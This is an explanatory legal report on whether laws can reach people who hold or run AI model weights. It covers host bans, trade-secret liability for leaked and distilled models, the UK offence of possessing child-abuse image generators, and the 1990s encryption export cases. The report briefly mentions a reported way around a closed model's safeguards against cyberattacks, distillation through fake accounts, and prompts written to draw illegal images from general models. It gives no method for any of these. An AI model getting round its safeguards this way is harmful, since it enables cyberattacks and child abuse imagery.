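Congress took a similar approach to TikTok. A 2024 law made it illegal for app stores and internet hosts to distribute or support TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The law has no criminal penalties and doesn't penalise people for having or using the app. An app store or host that breaks it can be fined up to $5,000 for each American user it helped to get or keep the app.

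Congress could apply the same design to models, but only by passing a new law. The TikTok law covers apps on which users share content with one another, not weight files. Under a similar law for models, Hugging Face would be the obvious defendant, and a model with one million American downloaders could expose it to a fine of up to $5 billion. A fine that large would make any American host remove the files. The law wouldn't affect copies that people already had or downloads from hosts abroad.

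### Leaked weights as trade secrets

The federal trade-secret statute, 18 U.S.C. 1832, punishes anyone who knowingly "receives, buys, or possesses" a trade secret that they know was stolen or taken without authorisation. The maximum sentence is 10 years. The statute has been in force for decades and can cover model weights, whether or not they come from China.

The prosecution must prove that the information is valuable because it is not generally known, and that its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also prove that the accused knew the information was stolen, intended to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A person who copied the weights of a closed American model from a thief and used them to start a competing service would fit this description well.

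The 2023 leak of Meta's first Llama model is a harder case. Meta had offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted them as a BitTorrent download on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly, and Meta sent takedown notices to websites. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta that June, questioning its release of the model. Nobody is known to have been prosecuted for keeping a copy.

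A hobbyist who downloaded Llama that month may well have known it was leaked. But running it on a home computer out of curiosity doesn't show an intent to profit at Meta's expense. The weights were also becoming less secret by the day. In a 1995 civil case about Scientology texts that a former member had put online, a federal judge in Virginia reasoned that merely downloading a secret from the internet isn't misappropriation.

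That reasoning doesn't protect everyone. In 2004 William Genovese, a Connecticut man, obtained leaked source code for Microsoft Windows and offered it for sale through his website. He argued that the code was no longer secret once it was on the internet. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the case, because a leaked secret can keep its protection until it becomes generally known. Genovese pleaded guilty and received two years in prison. His knowledge and motive were easy to prove because he was selling the code and had advertised it as stolen. A start-up that sold access to a leaked model in the first days after the leak would be in a similar position, unlike someone who downloaded the same model a year later, when it was on thousands of machines.

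Knowledge can be hard to prove even for a new leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people spent several days guessing where it came from. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of the company's models, which a customer's employee had leaked. The statute requires knowledge, and people who downloaded the model before he confirmed its origin may have had only suspicions.

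### Are distilled models stolen goods?

Some people in Washington and the AI industry would treat Chinese models as stolen even when their makers published them deliberately. Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China’s open-source models*, wrote that American AI labs see them as "essentially stolen goods". The claim is that Chinese companies used fake accounts to distil American models. If the models were legally stolen goods, anyone who knowingly kept one might be handling stolen property.

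The facts are in dispute. Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, and officials claimed that it had copied Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denies distilling Kimi K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. Uren reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, even though OpenAI has a commercial reason to blame it. None of this rules out distillation, but a prosecutor would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

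Proving distillation would not be enough to prove theft of a trade secret. The American company's weights never leave its servers, and the Chinese company receives only the answers that the service sends to its customers. Trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it. However, the labs could cite *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Fake accounts and broken terms of service would strengthen the labs' argument against the company that did the distilling.

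The argument is much weaker against a user. A person with Kimi K3 on their computer has weights that Moonshot trained, not Anthropic's, and probably can't recover any of Anthropic's secrets from the file. To be guilty, they would also have to know that the model contained stolen secrets, and all they have to go on is a public accusation and a denial. The statute on stolen goods also fits poorly. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York threw out the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who had copied the bank's trading code, partly because purely electronic code did not count as "goods" under that law.

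Just Security argues that companies with such complaints should take them to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing imports. That would avoid criminal law altogether, but the Federal Circuit's decision in the dental-aligner case limits the commission's authority to material things, so the commission probably couldn't stop a download.

### What the Trump administration considered and what it did

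According to Axios, the administration considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025. Officials who worried about holding back innovation stopped all four. Interest returned in July 2026, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.

| Measure considered in 2025 | Whom it would bind | Effect on a person running a model at home | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entries for several Chinese labs | Anyone exporting to the labs | Could still download, but would need a licence to send unpublished code back | Zhipu listed since January 2025; no known new listings over distillation |
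| Security advisory about Chinese labs | Nobody | None in law | Three security agencies issued a joint advisory in September 2026 |
| Executive order making US hosts guarantee a model's security and accept liability for breaches | US companies that host Chinese models | None directly, though hosted versions might disappear | No order announced |
| Supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models | Depends on the rules; the underlying power extends to use | Possibly a ban on downloading or running | No rule announced |

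Only the last of these could plausibly have made a private user's conduct illegal, and even then Commerce could have exempted users, as it did with Kaspersky.

In August 2026 the White House adopted a framework for testing advanced AI that lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the framework is voluntary and that none of it is meant to restrict open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, thought the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 and that officials were negotiating limits on Chinese models separately.

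Uren wrote in July that the administration "seems certain" to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, but Zhou found that by mid-October it had listed none over distillation and had issued no broad new policy on the practice. Business opposition may be part of the reason. Just Security reported that 179 AI companies backed a letter opposing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Zhou also writes that Anthropic made distillation harder by banning tens of thousands of accounts and limiting access to its models' reasoning. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, suggested that such defences could make government action less urgent.

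In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule restricts chip sales to data centres run by third parties abroad (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It may slow the development of future Chinese models, but it places no duty on an American who downloads one.

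A ban on particular models remains possible. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred targeted bans to a general one. The House chairmen's November report also does not recommend restricting private use. Its 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Under such a rule, an engineer at a power company might not be allowed to run Kimi K3 on control-room computers, but could still run a smaller Chinese model on a laptop at home.

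## What does the UK's offence of possessing an image-generating model cover?

The offence covers image generators made or adapted to create sexual images of children, but not general-purpose image models, even if their owner plans to misuse them. Parliament created it in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, 2026, but ministers do not appear to have brought the section into force. When they do, the UK will be one of the few places where a person could go to prison just for possessing a model.

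### The offence

Section 72 adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which covers England and Wales. A person commits the offence by making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing, even if nobody has produced an image with it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

"Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Weights are plainly information in electronic form, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether they are software. "Facilitating" the creation of the images is enough, so a file that works only in combination with a general model would probably count.

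The images are those that English law already bans. They include indecent photographs of children, computer-made images that look like such photographs, and "prohibited images", which can include drawings and cartoons. The offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland are almost identical, but the Scottish one leaves out drawings and cartoons. A tool made only to produce cartoons could therefore be illegal in England but legal in Scotland, at least under this offence.

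The maximum sentence for possessing an indecent photograph of a child is also five years, but for possessing a prohibited drawing it is three. Someone who has a tool for making such drawings therefore risks a longer sentence than someone who has the drawings themselves. The government could reply that one tool can produce any number of drawings, and judges can in any case pass a lower sentence.

Anyone in England and Wales who is sentenced to 12 months or more for the offence goes on the sex offenders' register. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies abroad. If a company commits it with a director's consent, the director is guilty too.

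Section 46A does not ban using a generator. Such a ban is largely unnecessary because making an indecent photograph of a child, including a computer-made one, already carries up to ten years in prison. The omission matters mainly for someone who sends prompts to a generator on another person's server. That user holds no weights, and people don't normally "possess" a service. The word "service" applies more naturally to someone who supplies one, so prosecutors would probably charge the operator under section 46A and the user over the images.

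### The government's reasons

AI-made abuse images were already illegal in the UK, but the models that offenders adapted to make them were not. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government gave the House of Lords this reason for the new offence in November 2025. If police found such a model but no images on a suspect's computer, they might have had no offence to charge.

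According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), offenders optimise ordinary models to generate abuse imagery, sometimes of a particular child, and some sell the results at a large profit. The images can show children the offender knows. Offenders also use them to groom and blackmail children, and the volume of fake images may make it harder for police to identify real victims.

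Most of the figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. It assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 it identified 3,443 AI-generated videos, an increase of 26,385% according to the factsheet. That percentage implies only about 13 videos the year before, so the count is more informative than the growth rate. Nearly two thirds of the videos fell into the most serious legal category.

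Other counts also show an increase. In a November 2025 press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government announced that reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled. DIGIT, a technology news site, put the IWF's total for January to October 2025 at 426 and reported that images of children under about two had risen from 5 to 92. The IWF has since found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

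These numbers are good evidence of a growing harm, but nearly all of them count images, and an image doesn't show whether it came from a specially adapted model or a general one. The most direct evidence about the tools is a single anonymous webpage, found by the IWF, that linked to models adapted to reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. The argument for banning possession is especially strong for those victims, because anyone with a copy of such a model can produce new abuse images of them at any time.

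### "Made or adapted"

A designer in Leeds who downloads a popular image model to make posters commits no offence by having it, even if it can produce illegal images, because its developer did not make it for that purpose. The legal test concerns what the model is for, so this would be true even if the training data had accidentally included abuse images. Section 111 of the same Act, on safety testing, also separates purpose from capability by distinguishing between investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology for prohibited material and testing whether the technology can produce it.

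Now suppose someone else trains the same model further so that it produces abuse images, and shares the result. The adapted version is a banned generator, and everyone who has a copy possesses one, whether or not they helped make it. Compressing or renaming the file would not change what it was adapted for. The designer's original copy remains legal, however many people misuse other copies. Because the UK offence depends on what a model was adapted for, it avoids the problem that derivatives cause for Hawley's bill, which depends on where a model was "developed or produced".

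A third person downloads the ordinary model, changes nothing and intends to make illegal images with it. On the natural reading of section 46A, this person is not yet guilty, because an owner's intentions do not alter what a model was made for. The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 supports that reading. It defines an offensive weapon as something made or adapted for causing injury, or something that the person carrying it intends to use that way, so a kitchen knife can qualify if its carrier intends to injure someone with it. Section 46A repeats "made or adapted" but leaves out the part about intention.

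Police may therefore have to wait until this person makes an image or attempts to. That is a real drawback, but adding intention to the offence would have exposed owners of ordinary models to arguments about what they privately planned to do. The person might also commit the offence without training anything, because a saved file of instructions written to get illegal images out of a general model is, read literally, information made to facilitate their creation.

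The offence is harder to apply when the purpose is mixed or unclear. People remove the safeguards from open models for many reasons, including to make legal adult pictures. Someone who does this has adapted the model, perhaps not to make abuse images, but the altered copy may produce them more readily. The section has no word such as "primarily" or "solely", so it is unclear whether making illegal images must be the main purpose or can be one of several. A strict court could say that one illegal purpose is enough, while a court that wanted to protect ordinary users would look for something in the adaptation directed at children.

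It is also unclear whose purpose counts when several people have modified a model. A hobbyist who merges five models without knowing that one is a banned generator did not make the merged model to produce abuse images, but somebody did adapt one of its components for that purpose. Prosecutors would probably rely on evidence such as the data used to adapt the model, how sellers advertised it and where people exchanged it.

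The government says in the factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models. The wording should have that effect for a mainstream developer, but the section contains no exemption for developers, so their protection depends entirely on the words "made or adapted".

Parliament was more explicit in a related offence, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which covers tools for making fake intimate images, often called nudification apps. The test is whether a reasonable person would think that the accused made or supplied the tool for that use, and there is a defence for those who took all reasonable steps to prevent images of people who had not consented. The offence does not cover possession, and its maximum sentence is three years. The Act therefore penalises those who make or supply nudification tools, but extends liability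 to users only for tools designed to make child sexual abuse images.

### The defences

Section 46A does not require the prosecution to prove that the accused knew what the model was for. Ignorance is one of several defences, which the accused has to prove.

| Defence | Charges it applies to | What the accused must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited receipt | Possession | Someone sent the generator without any request for it, and the accused did not keep it for an unreasonable time |
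| Ignorance | Possession, supply and offering to supply | The accused did not know that it was a generator and had no cause to suspect it |
| Dealing with crime | All | The accused acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world |
| Intelligence work | All | The accused was a member of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ and acted for its functions |
| Online safety regulation | All | The accused worked for or assisted Ofcom, the communications regulator, and acted for its online safety functions |

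English courts normally take "prove" to mean that the accused must show the defence is more likely true than not. A jury that thought there was a 40% chance of innocent ignorance would have to convict if the prosecution had proved everything else. Courts have occasionally softened this rule to protect the presumption of innocence. In 2004, for example, the House of Lords held that people accused of belonging to a banned terrorist organisation only needed to raise evidence for one defence, which the prosecution then had to disprove.

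A defendant could ask for the same treatment under section 46A, but section 92 of the Act, on obstructing reports of child abuse, makes that harder. It expressly requires the accused only to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor would argue that Parliament could have written this lighter rule into section 46A and chose not to.

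"No cause to suspect" is also hard to prove. Someone who downloaded a blandly named model from a mainstream site would have a good chance, but someone who got the same file from a forum where people discussed abuse images would not, even if they sincerely claimed never to have looked into it.

The prosecution still has to prove possession, including control over the file. In 2006 the Court of Appeal held in *R v Porter* that a man who had deleted illegal images did not possess them if he could no longer get them back. Deleting a model should likewise end possession of it, unless the owner has the skill and software to recover it.

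The defences leave a gap for people who find a generator inside something they asked for. Suppose a researcher downloads a large collection of models and discovers a month later that one is illegal. The ignorance defence covers that month but not the time after the discovery. It is arguable whether the defence for people sent a generator without requesting it applies, because the researcher requested the collection. A court would probably be generous to someone who deleted the model the afternoon they found it, and the police would be unlikely to pursue them. Someone who kept it for a week to write a blog post about it would be at much greater risk.

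Section 46A has no general defence of having a legitimate reason, although English law provides one for possessing indecent photographs and the 2026 Act provides one for several new pornography offences. Researchers would have to rely on the defence for preventing or detecting crime. That defence isn't limited to the police, so it could plausibly protect a university team building software to detect abuse images. A journalist investigating the trade in these models, or an academic studying them out of scientific interest, would have a weaker claim.

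### Hosts and safety testers

The Act separately protects internet service providers, a term that includes anyone who provides a service over the internet. That is broad enough to cover Hugging Face as well as a broadband company. Providers are not guilty merely because they carry a user's data or store it temporarily to speed up delivery.

A provider that stores users' files for longer is protected if it did not know about the generator when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly after finding out. This is more generous than the rule for individuals, who lose the ignorance defence once they have cause to suspect, even if they don't actually know. A practical reason for the difference is that a site with millions of files can't inspect each one closely. The protection covers only storage, so it doesn't apply to a company that runs a banned generator and sells access to it.

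Safety testing required another solution, because developers may have to try generating abuse images to find out whether their model can make them, and making one is a crime. In November 2025, the Home Office minister David Hanson wrote to the opposition that the law either blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to serious legal risk, so they could not check whether their safeguards worked (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The original bill would have allowed authorised testing only for child abuse material. The government extended the permission to cover extreme pornography, fake intimate images and advice on grooming.

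Section 111 lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including the one in section 46A. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw it. Parliament has to approve the regulations in draft, according to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The press release named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. DIGIT reported that the government "has approved" charities and companies to test, but the power was then only an amendment to a bill. Section 111 has been in force since June 29, 2026, but testers have no defence under it until ministers make the regulations and authorise them.

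A tester can legally possess a general model but needs this defence for any illegal images a test might produce. With an adapted model, they need it as soon as they have the file. Section 111 does not protect independent researchers without authorisation, so they could download an ordinary open model but could not safely test whether it makes illegal images.

### Is it in force?

The offence, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is probably not yet in force. In August 2026 the official text still marked the section as "prospective", meaning that it had not started. Under section 255, most of the Act starts on dates that the Secretary of State sets by regulation. *MOJ circular*, a notice by Powell that the safeguarding trainer SAFEcic published on November 9, lists newly started offences. It includes sections on pornography and child abduction but not section 72. This is only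 weak evidence that section 72 had not started, because the circular did not try to cover the whole Act.

The ban on making and supplying nudification tools is already in force. It took effect on June 29, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October. The government may want the testing regulations ready before it brings section 72 into force, so that authorised testers never risk prosecution, but it has not given this as a reason.

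Until section 72 comes into force, possessing an adapted model is not an offence under it, although illegal images made with the model are already criminal under other laws. The section has no grace period for existing owners, so anyone who still has an adapted model on the day it comes into force will be committing the offence.

### Rules in other countries

The European Union's AI Act does not regulate someone who privately runs a model at home, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on those who deploy AI systems. The EU's directive on child sexual abuse, which the European Commission proposed to revise in 2024, is a more likely route to criminal liability. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted for a version that would also criminalise AI systems designed or adapted mainly for such abuse. The word "mainly" would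 resolve one of the questions the British text leaves open, in favour of people with general models. Each member state would still have to write its own offence, because a directive works through national laws. In mid-2026 the IWF was still urging the EU to act.

In Australia, Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill in July 2025 to make it a crime to download or supply technology designed to create child abuse material. The proposed maximum sentence was 15 years, three times the British maximum. Bills from individual members rarely become law in Australia. The country's existing rules for AI tools place more responsibility on suppliers. Since December 2024, a binding standard from its online safety regulator has required sites that distribute models to reduce the risk that people use them to make such material. Companies that do not comply face civil penalties.

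Unlike the UK offence, a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 does not cover mere possession. It imposes civil penalties for developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images, so a developer who can point to any genuine lawful purpose may escape liability. Louisiana's new offence also excludes people who only keep a finished model.

Tennessee's law is the closest to section 46A, since it also punishes possession of a tool because of its purpose. The two differ mainly in who must prove what the defendant knew. The Tennessee bill, as introduced, required the state to prove that the accused possessed the software "knowingly", so a jury with a reasonable doubt about whether the defendant understood what a file was should acquit. Under section 46A, the defendant would have to persuade the jury that they probably did not know what it was and had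 no cause to suspect.

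## What do the encryption export rules show?

The encryption export rules show how hard it is for a government to contain software that people can copy and publish, but they give much less support to a law that punishes users. Strong encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, US law listed it as a munition, alongside tanks and body armour. Exporting it without a licence was a crime, but Americans could lawfully have and use it within the country.

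### The crime of exporting encryption

The Arms Export Control Act let the President list "defense articles" and require a licence to export them. The State Department put software that could keep information secret on this list, because American intelligence agencies intercepted foreign communications and encryption made them harder to read. Willfully exporting a listed item without a licence carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. According to an *amicus brief* that the privacy group EPIC filed in one of the court cases, anyone who published a listed item without a licence was also criminally liable.

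"Export" was defined so broadly that a person could commit the offence without sending anything abroad. It could include showing software to a foreign national inside the United States. Officials also treated posting software on the internet as an export, because foreigners could download it. The Commerce Department wrote the internet rule into its regulations when it took over most encryption controls in December 1996, with an exception for people who took precautions to keep foreign users out.

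The Act also let the President control imports of defense articles, but the government did not use that power against encryption. An American could download an encryption program from a server in Finland and use it freely. The rules affected ordinary users mainly when they travelled, because taking a laptop with encryption software abroad counted as an export. In February 1996 the State Department exempted such trips if the software was for the traveller's own use.

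### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

Phil Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. In June 1991 someone posted it on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, and it soon spread around the world. Federal prosecutors in San Jose spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported it. Arthur, writing in *The Independent*, gave the maximum sentence as 51 months. That figure probably came from the federal sentencing guidelines, since the statute allowed ten years.

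Zimmermann consistently denied putting PGP on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer, quoted in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, said Zimmermann "gave it to friends" as a political statement and never intentionally exported it. To convict him, prosecutors would have had to prove that he was responsible for the export and knew it was unlawful.

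Prosecutors closed the Zimmermann investigation in January 1996 without charging anyone and would not say why. William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, warned that the decision did not change the law. "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996), a mailing-list post. No court ever ruled on whether posting PGP was a crime. Americans who only ran the program had not broken the export rules.

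### Karn and the book that could leave the country

In February 1994 Philip Karn, a software engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier. The book included source code, the human-readable form of a program, for several encryption methods. The department replied that the book was not on its munitions list. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department said the disk was a munition. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times and sued.

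In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the department put on the list. He assumed that the code was speech, but found that the government was regulating it for what it could do, not for the ideas in it. He therefore applied a version of intermediate scrutiny, which the rule passed. He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because a reader would have to type or scan the printed code before using it.

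Karn had argued that controlling the disk was pointless, since foreigners could already get the same code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to weigh this argument because he considered it a challenge to the President's foreign policy. He added that, without the rule, more encryption products would be available to foreign intelligence targets. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after responsibility for the rules had moved to the Commerce Department.

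That year PGP's makers used the distinction between print and disk to get around the export rules by publishing the source code of a new version as a set of books. Volunteers in Europe then scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program. This took a good deal of time, but the rules did not keep the software in the country. Nobody could do the same with a large AI model. At 1,000 numbers to a page, the weights of Kimi K3 would fill about 2.8 billion pages.

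### Bernstein and the withdrawn opinion

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle, which he had described in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, but it exempted the paper after he sued in 1995. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself because he had left out an essential component.

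Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. She then held that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's licensing rules.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Under the export rules, officials could refuse a licence on vague national-security grounds, could take as long as they liked once an application reached the President, and did not have to defend their decision in court. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, replied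 that most people want encryption code in order to encrypt their messages and have no interest in the ideas it expresses.

The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no view on object code, the form of software that a computer can run. It also based the decision on Bernstein's right to speak, "not the rights of foreign listeners to hear". Someone who only wants to download a model is in the position of a listener.

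The opinion stood for less than five months before the court voted on September 30, 1999, to have a larger panel rehear the case and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 9th Cir. 1999). The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. She held in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. McCullagh (2003) reported that the case ended only after the government gave assurances that it would not enforce parts of the regulations.

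Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the withdrawn opinion does not bind any court, even in the western states. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls Patel's 1997 ruling the leading case on encryption and free speech. Other judges may find that ruling persuasive, but they do not have to follow it because it came from a trial court.

### Junger

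Peter Junger taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. He also worried that he might be unable to admit foreign students to his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department about five programs, and it told him that four were subject to the encryption rules. He could export a printed textbook chapter of his containing encryption code, but he would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained controlled software.

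In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It reversed a trial judge's ruling that encryption source code was too functional to count as protected speech. Courts still consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and national security can outweigh the right to publish. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would materially reduce it. Because the Commerce Department had just changed its export rules, the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

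*Junger*, unlike the *Bernstein* opinion, is still binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But it concerns source code that a person wrote and others could read, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Karn, Bernstein and Junger all wanted to distribute code, and none of them had to argue for a right to keep or run it, because the government had never tried to take that right away.

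### Why the government gave way

For most of the 1990s, the main technical limit was the length of the key, which is a string of ones and zeros. A brute-force attack on a message tries every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, while a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

| Date | Change to the US export rules |
|---|---|
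| 1992 | Companies can get quick approval for mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| Late 1996 | Commerce takes over non-military encryption; companies can export 56-bit products for two years if they promise to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key |
| Late 1998 | Companies can export 56-bit products to most countries after one review, without key recovery |
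| January 2000 | Companies can export retail products of any strength to most countries after one review; anyone can post public source code after notifying the government |

Business pressure was an important reason for the change. American companies complained that foreign customers would not buy weak encryption when they could get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Weak keys were also becoming useless. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. Online shopping and banking also gave millions of people a lawful need for encryption.

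In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who ran Commerce's export controls during most of this period, lists encryption among several technologies for which strict American controls encouraged buyers to find foreign substitutes. He doesn't conclude that exports should be unrestricted, because he thinks widely sold American technology will eventually reach hostile governments as well.

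The lawsuits probably helped too, since the January 2000 rules came out while the Ninth Circuit was preparing to rehear *Bernstein*. But the government never lost a final ruling on encryption exports, and the courts did not force it to give up its controls. It kept some of them, including limits on exports to embargoed countries.

### Countries that restricted use

France went further than the United States by regulating the use of encryption within the country. Under a law of December 1990, anyone using encryption to keep messages secret generally needed the government's permission. A 1996 law relaxed this for weak encryption and for people who deposited their keys with an approved organisation. In January 1999 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that he would abandon the restrictions, saying that they severely limited the use of encryption in France without helping the authorities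 much against criminals. Within two months the government had lifted restrictions on the use of keys of up to 128 bits, and a 2004 law removed the remaining restrictions on use.

In April 1995, Russian President Boris Yeltsin signed a decree that prohibited people and companies from developing, making, selling or operating encryption tools without a licence from the state communications agency. Within a few years, ordinary web browsers contained encryption, so the decree, read literally, required a licence from anyone who shopped or banked online. A later licensing law exempted companies that maintain encryption for their own needs.

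Nobody seems to have reliable figures on how many people obeyed either country's rules. PGP was free and easy to download, and neither government is known for prosecuting private users. Suppliers were easier to control because they needed approval to sell their products and had a business to lose. The record suggests that two governments with the power to act against users mostly left them alone. It does not prove that a ban on use must fail, since a government might have enforced one harder.

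### The published exclusion and the 2025 control on weights

Today's export rules still cover software and technical information. Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal limits on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The published exclusion exempts most published material, so a developer who posts weights for anyone to download and share generally needs no licence, even if people in China download them. In the 1990s the exclusion did not cover encryption software in electronic form, which is why Bernstein and Junger needed permission to post theirs.

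In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations per second would take about 116 days to do that. Published weights were exempt. The threshold would also have risen if someone published a model trained with more computing power, because restricting exports of a closed model achieves little when people abroad can download a more capable one.

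*The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, criticises the exemption for leaving most open-source AI development outside the controls. But Just Security argues that controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them. With or without the exemption, the rule placed duties on exporters and none on Americans who ran a model at home. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

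### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the department worried someone had found a way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

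The legal basis was questionable. Both models were closed, so customers never received the weights, and Commerce had treated giving customers remote use of a computer as a service outside the export rules in 2009 guidance. The government had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by July 1, so the episode settled little about what counts as an export.

A duty on a supplier can affect users who have broken no law. When encryption exports were restricted, American companies sometimes sold the weak export version at home too, because maintaining two versions was a nuisance. A rule on foreign nationals also affects the supplier's own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American labs were born abroad, though those who are now citizens or permanent residents would not normally count as foreign under export law.

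Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the directive pushed customers towards foreign open-weight models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off. The company must have built the model well before then, so the directive can have influenced only the timing and marketing of its release. Still, a foreign business that had just lost access to Fable 5 had an obvious reason to prefer weights on its own computers.

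The government's later approach is harder to assess. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's framework for AI models a de facto licensing system and notes that it had not been made public by mid-October. It was therefore unclear which models the framework covered. The judges in the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion objected to a licensing system partly because applicants had little idea how officials would decide.

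### How far the comparison goes

The comparison with encryption holds best for copying. Prosecutors could investigate Zimmermann, but they could not recall PGP from computers that already had it. Published weights are just as hard to recall. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints". The plausible chokepoints are places where a few companies still control access, such as the sale of advanced chips or the storage of unreleased weights, and not laptops that already hold a downloaded model.

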